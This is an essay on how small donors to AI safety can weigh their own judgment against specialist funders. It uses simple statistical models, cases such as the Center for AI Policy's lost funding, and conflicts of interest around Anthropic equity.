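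The calculation depends on *m*. If 100 hours of reading would barely improve a non-specialist's choice among AI safety projects, she gains almost nothing from the lottery. If she wins, she also still has to find the 100 hours. *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries* objects that a friend who asks where you gave this year will hear that you swapped $10,000 for a 1% chance of donating $1 million, and may decide that you are irresponsible. That matters if you hope to persuade your friends to give.

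Giving What We Can ran 16 donor lotteries from 2018, with $4.7 million in winnings. In one, 21 people put in about $109,000 towards a guaranteed pot of $200,000. Donors got a tax receipt when they paid, according to Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery*, and the organisation published the winner's choices even if the winner stayed anonymous. It stopped running lotteries to concentrate on its pledge, and in April 2025 it was talking to EA Funds and CEA about taking them over. Any new host would need its own legal and financial arrangements. Two people, Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, ran the first lottery in early 2017, so ten friends with $20,000 each could run their own, preferably with legal advice.

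## How the three doubts should change a donor's deference

Donors hand over the whole decision when they use a fund, regrantor or lottery, but they can also defer on only part of it. They need to know whether a project would do harm, whether it is better than the others they could fund, and whether AI safety deserves their money at all. They can trust a specialist on one of these questions and overrule the same specialist on another.

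Specialists have a large advantage over donors in judging which projects could backfire. A grantmaker who has read hundreds of applications knows which past campaigns annoyed officials and which applicants have a bad reputation, and a donor can't easily find out either. Specialists also know which other projects are seeking funding, information the donor needs to compare projects.

They have less of an advantage on whether the cause is worth funding. Most people who work in AI safety chose the field because they already thought it mattered, so their agreement is weak evidence that it does. The answer also depends on how much the donor cares about future generations compared with a child who may die of malaria this year, which only she can decide.

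### Weighing a donor's estimate against a specialist's

Suppose a donor and a specialist each estimate how much good a project does per dollar. The donor's estimates have a standard deviation of 3 around the true value, so call 3 her typical error. The specialist's typical error is 1. If their mistakes are unrelated, the most accurate way to combine the estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of the typical error:

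weight ∝ 1 / error²

The donor's estimate has a weight of 1/9 and the specialist's has a weight of 1, so her view should make up 10% of the combined estimate and the specialist's 90%. If she thinks the project is worth 6 units per dollar and the specialist thinks it is worth 1, the combined estimate is 1.5. Its typical error is 0.95, which makes it only slightly more accurate than the specialist's estimate alone.

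If she overrates herself, her opinion makes the estimate worse. A donor who wrongly believes her typical error is also 1 would give both views equal weight and arrive at 3.5. Estimates made that way have a typical error of about 1.6, so she would do better to ignore her own view.

Her mistakes may also overlap with the specialist's. Many donors learn about AI safety from the same newsletters, podcasts and forum posts that grantmakers read and write. If *ρ* is the correlation between her errors and the specialist's, the best weight on her own view is:

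(1 − 3*ρ*) / (10 − 6*ρ*)

This weight is 10% when *ρ* is 0, about 5% when it is 0.2, and zero when it is one third. At that point her opinion is mostly a less accurate copy of the specialist's. A donor who wants to be a useful check on a grantmaker therefore gains little by reading what the grantmaker reads. She gains more from information the grantmaker hasn't seen, such as a conversation with an official whom the applicant has lobbied.

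The model works only for questions that have a right answer, and the donor has to guess everyone's typical error in a field where funders rarely find out how wrong they were. But it does show how much better informed a specialist has to be before the donor should defer almost completely. A specialist whose errors are a third the size of hers should get 90% of the weight, while one whose errors are two thirds the size should get only about 69%.

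### When funders share their mistakes

Five funders who agree about a project seem more convincing than one. How much more depends on whether they would have made the same mistake. If each funder's estimate has the same variance and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average of *n* funders is:

single variance × (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*)

Averaging shrinks the second part, because unrelated mistakes tend to cancel out. It does nothing to the first part, the mistakes they share.

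| Funders in the average | Variance if *r* = 0 | Variance if *r* = 0.3 | Variance if *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

With an *r* of 0.6, five funders are about as accurate as one and a half independent ones, and even a thousand would be no better than 1.7. For the donor with a typical error of 3, these shared mistakes raise the best weight on her own view from 2% to 7%. They therefore make a long list of backers less impressive, but give a non-specialist little reason to trust her own judgment instead.

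Nobody has measured *r* for AI safety funders, and we can't infer it from how often they agree, since two funders may agree because both are right. The sources of their opinions are more informative, and these overlap a lot. Lightcone Commons has fifteen confirmed evaluators, according to Manifund. They include Lowe Lundin, who runs the Transformative AI Fund, and Caleb Parikh, who advises it. Zvi has evaluated applications for both Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A project with support from all three organisations may therefore have impressed fewer people than the donor thinks.

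Kat Woods took the opposite view in the 2023 argument over her network of fifty funders. She wanted "a ton of uncorrelated minds" to try different strategies. The formula partly supports her. Suppose fifty newcomers each have a typical error of 2, twice that of a specialist, but come from such different backgrounds that *r* is only 0.1. The variance of their average is 0.47, lower than the 0.68 for five specialists who think alike.

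But that is the accuracy of their average, and her network let each funder act alone, so the most enthusiastic one could decide whether a project got money. To benefit from their different views, the funders would have had to pool their opinions before anyone paid. Recruiting more people from the same circles would also have added little, because with an *r* of 0.6, going from five funders to fifty reduces the variance of the average only from 0.68 to 0.61.

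### The Center for AI Policy

Green-Lowe's lobbying group, the Center for AI Policy, lost its funding, and people still interpret the loss differently. He says that several conversations and emails with the main AI safety donors left him confused about why they had declined to fund the group. They told him that other opportunities looked more valuable but didn't explain how they had measured this.

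At least one major donor described estimating how much good the group's proposed laws would do if they passed, then asking how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe didn't see why this method counted against him. He thought his proposals were less likely to pass than other groups' but would do much more good if they did. He could be right, since a law with a 1% chance of passing that would do 100 units of good is worth as much as one with a 10% chance that would do 10. But if the funder looked mainly at how close a bill had come to passing, an ambitious group would score badly whatever its bill was worth.

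One commenter suspected that the real cause was the departure of Thomas Larsen, who co-founded the group and left in the spring of 2024, less than a year after it started. Larsen was well connected in AI safety, and the commenter guessed that funders had given money because they knew and trusted him. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and was frustrated that the group was too weak to succeed in the short time he thought was left. The daily work also didn't suit his skills in research, forecasting and long-form writing.

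Another commenter thought that if funders had withdrawn because one man lost faith, they trusted individuals far too much and institutions too little. The commenter thought hostile press coverage would have been just as bad a reason to withdraw, since lobbyists should expect some pushback. Green-Lowe agreed with the first explanation, saying the funders had relied "far too heavily" on Larsen's exit, partly because they had no formal criteria.

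Larsen's exit was evidence against the group, because he knew it from the inside and two of his reasons bore on whether it could succeed. Green-Lowe agreed that it would most likely fail, though he thought the stakes made it worth trying. But if five funders each rate the group lower because Larsen left, a donor who treats their refusals as five separate judgments is mostly counting Larsen's opinion five times.

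One commenter on the discussion came close to doing this. The commenter felt unable to judge an advocacy group from outside, because so much depends on whether it is offending people, proposing unrealistic policies or taking attention from better groups. Funders had seen Green-Lowe's case and still weren't paying, so the commenter deferred to the funders' judgment. Green-Lowe replied that these were excellent criteria. If a funder had named people he had offended or explained why his proposals were unrealistic, he would probably have accepted that the money was better spent elsewhere. But he said the funders had given him only their conclusions.

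This doesn't prove that funders copied each other. Green-Lowe was arguing against the people who had refused him, and Open Philanthropy did explain in its refusal email that it doubted the group's political skill. Several funders may have reached the same conclusion separately. A donor in late 2024 could not have known which had happened, but she would have learned more by asking each funder whether it had talked to anyone who had met the group's staff than by counting the refusals. Another comment in the discussion made the broader point that funding can't become more diverse if donors all follow the large funders without understanding their motives.

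### How each doubt changes the answer

Crowding weakens the case for copying a large funder's choices. The funder's support is good evidence that a project has a high value per dollar, *v*, but it also raises *f*, the share of the donor's gift that the funder would otherwise have covered. As before, *w*, the value of the large funder's last grant, is set at 1.

| Share the large funder would have covered | Value of her dollar if *v* is 2 | Value of her dollar if *v* is 4 |
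|---|---|---|
| *f* = 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| *f* = 0.1 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

Finding a project that is twice as good adds only 0.4 to what her dollar achieves when *f* is 0.8, but 1.8 when *f* is 0.1. Good advice therefore helps most with projects that large funders haven't supported, where the least advice is available.

The possibility of harm gives a donor a reason to listen to warnings more than endorsements. Suppose a project does 2 units of good per dollar if it is harmless and 10 units of harm if it isn't, and she starts with a 5% estimate of the chance of harm. Its expected value is 1.4, better than the 1 she could get elsewhere. If she then hears a warning that is five times as likely for a harmful project as for a harmless one, the chance of harm rises to 21% and the expected value falls to −0.5, so she no longer funds it. An equally strong endorsement, five times as likely for a harmless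 project, would have lowered the chance of harm to 1% and raised the expected value to only about 1.9, which wouldn't have changed her decision.

People also have less to gain from giving a warning, unless they compete with the applicant. The donor should still ask whether the critic looked at the work, whether the complaint is specific, and whether it would apply equally to projects the critic likes. A rumour that reaches her through four people should count as one warning. A refusal that doesn't mention harm is much weaker evidence that a project is harmful, because most rejected projects are merely unpromising.

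The donor's lack of expertise is a reason to let someone else choose the project. Delegating helps most when projects differ greatly in value and the other person's errors are much smaller than hers. It helps less when the projects are all close to a fund's cutoff, where even specialists become unreliable. Delegating to a fund also means delegating the choice of *f*, and a fund that mostly supports famous groups may judge them well but still add little.

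These reasons conflict when large funders have left a project alone. The project is attractive because nobody else is likely to pay for it, but those funders may have had a good reason to refuse, such as a risk of harm. The donor is inexperienced, so she has reason to leave the decision to a specialist, but the specialist may well work for one of the funders that refused. It usually helps most to find out why the large funders aren't there. If the law or the preferences of its own donor keep a funder out of an area, that funder hasn't judged the projects in it, so she can support one without overruling anybody.

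### Avoiding what a large funder supports

A forum post for non-expert donors discusses "coattailing", or following funders who know more. Michael Dickens, the donor who compared 28 organisations in late 2024, did roughly the opposite. As a rule of thumb, he didn't want to fund anything Open Philanthropy had funded. This was because he was 80% confident that Open Philanthropy had bad judgment on AI policy, not because he was worried about crowding.

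A commenter called this bizarre. Dickens could reasonably ignore Open Philanthropy's opinion, the commenter argued, but he was treating its support as a reason not to give, which would make sense only if every policy group belonged to one of two opposing camps. The commenter would have been more sympathetic to an argument that other kinds of policy work were neglected.

Dickens answered that Open Philanthropy seemed unwilling to support policy groups that put extinction risk first or that worked against AI companies. He wanted to fund groups that did both, so he took Open Philanthropy's support as weak to moderate evidence that a group had a strategy he didn't believe in. He added that the rule hadn't mattered much, because he had looked at what the groups were doing and no longer needed a shortcut.

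The weighting model supports the commenter as long as both sides are estimating the same thing and their errors are unrelated. Even if Dickens's typical error were 2 and Open Philanthropy's were 5, Open Philanthropy's opinion would deserve about 14% of the weight. A bad judge's opinion should move his estimate only a little, but still toward that opinion. Dickens's rule makes sense only if Open Philanthropy was choosing groups for a feature he disliked, which would be a disagreement about strategy that averaging can't resolve.

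Soon after he published his list, an Open Philanthropy staff member pointed out that it had recently recommended a grant to Palisade Research, one of his five top candidates. Applied strictly, his rule would have told him to drop a group he had just praised. (Another of the five was the Center for AI Policy.)

Looking at a group's activities also probably doesn't make a funder's opinion redundant. Dickens relied on public information and had not checked his notes with the groups. He described the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another of his top five, as aiming its work at the general public until one of its staff told him it also worked with policymakers. A commenter with a higher opinion of policy groups noted that much of their work is private. A large funder can ask about that work, so its opinion can reflect information that isn't public.

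Others defended him, pointing out that groups which keep their work secret can't expect small donors to give them credit for it. That is fair, but he knew he was missing information about these groups, which was a reason to give less weight to his own estimate of them. Crowding would have been a better reason for his rule, because a donor can think highly of Open Philanthropy's judgment and still avoid its grantees when her money would only replace part of its grant.

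### Limits and interests of the largest funders

Donors often discount Coefficient's opinion because of whose money it directs. In late 2024, when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, a member of its AI governance team acknowledged that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre policy advocacy. The staff member said this should hardly affect anyone's plans, because other funders had millions of dollars available for such work, perhaps tens of millions, and the team had found only a few opportunities it thought were good enough after years of searching.

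A critic estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. The critic argued that repeated disagreements would strain that relationship, so staff had an incentive to keep their views close to those of Good Ventures. The critic therefore expected the staff's estimates to be least accurate where Good Ventures cared most about its reputation. The staff member disputed the 95% figure and said that the AI team had plenty of internal disagreement about which grants were good enough.

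Coefficient has become less dependent on Good Ventures since then. According to Manifund, it directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, roughly a fifth of it from other donors. But the critic's argument doesn't require Good Ventures to supply all the money. Where a limit like this exists, a donor should read little into the absence of a Coefficient grant. A positive recommendation still deserves as much weight as before, because these limits stop Coefficient from funding good projects but don't make it fund bad ones.

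Financial interests are harder to handle. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and his and Tuna's stake was worth an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. They moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year. Tuna said they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Neither they nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI.

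The stake was then only about 2% of the couple's wealth, counting the roughly $10 billion in their foundation. The stake will have grown since, because Anthropic's value rose about fivefold between March 2026 and its listing in November, though the nonprofit may have sold some of the shares. The couple can't get richer from shares they have moved to the nonprofit. But the move only weakens the incentive, because their philanthropy still has more to spend if Anthropic does well.

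Coefficient has gone further with its own investments. On 22 October 2026 it announced that by default it would donate any equity it receives from for-profit AI and biosecurity companies directly to the Against Malaria Foundation. This is meant to keep its policy work "credibly independent" by ensuring that neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in companies that work might affect, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though the foundation will have to wait some time for any cash.

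This promise is costly, and it deals well with the conflict it was designed for. Coefficient can't fund a safety company, recommend a law that would require every AI developer to buy the company's product, and then collect the profit. But it still wants the companies it backs to succeed, both because it chose them and because it has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years. The words "by default" also allow exceptions, and the policy applies to shares Coefficient receives in future, so it doesn't cover the couple's earlier investment in Anthropic.

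It also doesn't cover the wealth of Coefficient's future clients. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and reports that people expect it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main vehicles for the new AI fortunes. The Next Web points out that the money comes from the same handful of companies whether founders, employees or the companies themselves give it. An adviser that hopes to win those donors has some reason not to offend them, even if it owns no shares.

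A writer on the EA Forum argued in 2026 that this could distort AI safety without anyone intending it. Donors who work at Anthropic would fund what they believed in, and would be less likely to believe in groups that wanted to stop Anthropic. The writer compared this to a drug company paying for the institute that tests its drugs, which is a problem even if the drugs are good and the researchers are honest. The writer predicted that, if the argument is right, within five years Anthropic shares should supply more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that call for binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the rest.

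It is too early to check either prediction, because so little of the Anthropic money has arrived. There is also evidence against them. An Open Philanthropy employee collected examples of its staff and grantees publicly criticising AI companies, though the list wrongly included two journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. Anthropic has paid for campaigns in favour of AI regulation. As the writer conceded, the company's thousands of employees don't all think alike.

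A donor can use the model to estimate roughly how much to discount funders with such ties. Suppose the five funders with an *r* of 0.6 also share an extra error, with a standard deviation of 1, because of their links to Anthropic. The variance of their average rises from 0.68 to 1.68. The donor should then raise the weight on her own view from 7% to 16%, which still leaves most of the weight on the funders' views.

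She can do better by applying the discount only where the interest matters. It matters a good deal when she is judging whether a group campaigning to halt Anthropic's training runs deserves money, but hardly at all when she is judging whether a biosecurity team can manage a laboratory. For questions like the first, she could look for a funder without those ties. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, according to Manifund, and no single donor dominates it.

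Funders who depend on the same companies may also run short of money at the same time. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund founder Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn, Moskovitz, the employees of AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation are all heavily exposed to AI. He asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted quoted an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. A donor whose savings aren't in AI companies could be unusually useful after such a crash, although another of Chen's commenters thought safety funding might matter less if AI had stalled.

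### Three ways to use $20,000

The donor with $20,000 and two free weekends might be choosing between a popular research group, an advocacy group that nobody else supports, and a small project run by someone she knows well. No funder has published advice on this choice. The rest of this section is analysis, and its numbers are invented unless a source is named.

**A popular research group.** Coefficient is giving Redwood Research, for example, more than $70 million over two years. At that rate, the grant provides as much as her gift in about five hours. She has little reason to spend her weekends studying the research. If funders put its value at 3 per dollar and she puts it at 5, giving her view 7% weight moves the estimate to 3.14. With an *f* of 0.8, her dollar achieves about 1.4, the same as if she had accepted the funders' figure.

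She would do better to ask the group whether it is trying to reduce its dependence on Good Ventures. If it is, and each dollar she gives lets Good Ventures give another, *f* is −1 and her dollar achieves 5.3. She can therefore defer on whether the group is good and harmless, and check for herself what her money would change. If it would change little, a fund or a regrantor who looks for smaller projects is the better choice.

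For **an unfunded advocacy group**, *f* is close to 0, so the value of a donation depends almost entirely on how good the group is. Suppose the donor starts with a 40% chance that it is strong and worth 6 units per dollar, a 50% chance that it is weak and achieves nothing, and a 10% chance that it does 10 units of harm. A funder that judges on merit would refuse 30% of strong groups and 90% of the others. A specific warning is five times as likely if the group is harmful.

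| What she learns | Strong | Weak | Harmful | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The large funder never supports groups of this type | 40% | 50% | 10% | 1.4 |
| One funder refused it on merit | 18% | 68% | 14% | −0.3 |
| Three funders refused it, two by copying the first | 18% | 68% | 14% | −0.3 |
| Three funders refused it on merit, independently | 2% | 81% | 16% | −1.5 |
| The large funder never supports this type, but someone gives a specific warning | 29% | 36% | 36% | −1.9 |

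If she knows only that large funders aren't paying, any of these rows could describe her situation. The gift is better than an alternative worth 1 only in the first row, so she needs to ask the group which funders it applied to and what they said, and then check with at least one of them. If she can't get an answer, she should probably give elsewhere.

In the first row, she still has to judge whether the group is strong. She can ask a former legislative aide or an official the group has met, since they are less likely to make the same mistakes as AI safety funders. She should also judge for herself how soon dangerous AI might arrive, because that affects whether a loud campaign is worth the risk. Specialists disagree so widely about the timing that deferring to one of them still means picking a side.

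Suppose a former colleague wants $20,000 to spend several months testing how AI models behave when given signs that nobody is monitoring them. The donor has seen him meet deadlines and admit mistakes for six years. When she judges whether he will do the work, her typical error might be 1, compared with 2 for a grantmaker who has had a single phone call with him, so her view deserves 80% of the weight. When they judge whether the method makes sense, her error is again 3 and the grantmaker's is 1, so her view deserves only 10%. Trevor Levin, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, argued in December 2024 that small donors still had opportunities, including work that large funders can't find or assess in time. People who already know the applicant have an advantage with such work, but only on the questions their knowledge covers.

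She should first ask her colleague to apply for one of BlueDot's rapid grants, which could cover the whole $20,000. The application takes about 15 minutes, according to Manifund. If BlueDot pays, she has learned that *f* would have been 1 and can use her money for something else. If it refuses, she can ask why. She is free to go ahead if the project was outside BlueDot's scope, but she may instead learn that somebody did the same study last year, which is the kind of thing she would have missed.

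If BlueDot gives no reason, she can pay a specialist for an hour to look for flaws and dangers in the plan. Without that opinion, she should use the average value of similar projects as a second opinion and move her own estimate toward it. Suppose small projects are worth 1 unit per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and she thinks this one is worth 6. If her typical error is 3, she should give her estimate 31% of the weight, which makes the project's expected value 2.5. If knowing her colleague well reduces that error to 2, the expected value is 3.5.

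Both figures are higher than the alternative's value of 1, so this may be her best option, provided the project can't do much damage. A private study that fails wastes only a few months. But if he wanted the same money to brief members of parliament on behalf of the whole field, her confidence in his character would be little help in judging the main risk, and she should decline if even one person who works with those members raises a specific objection.
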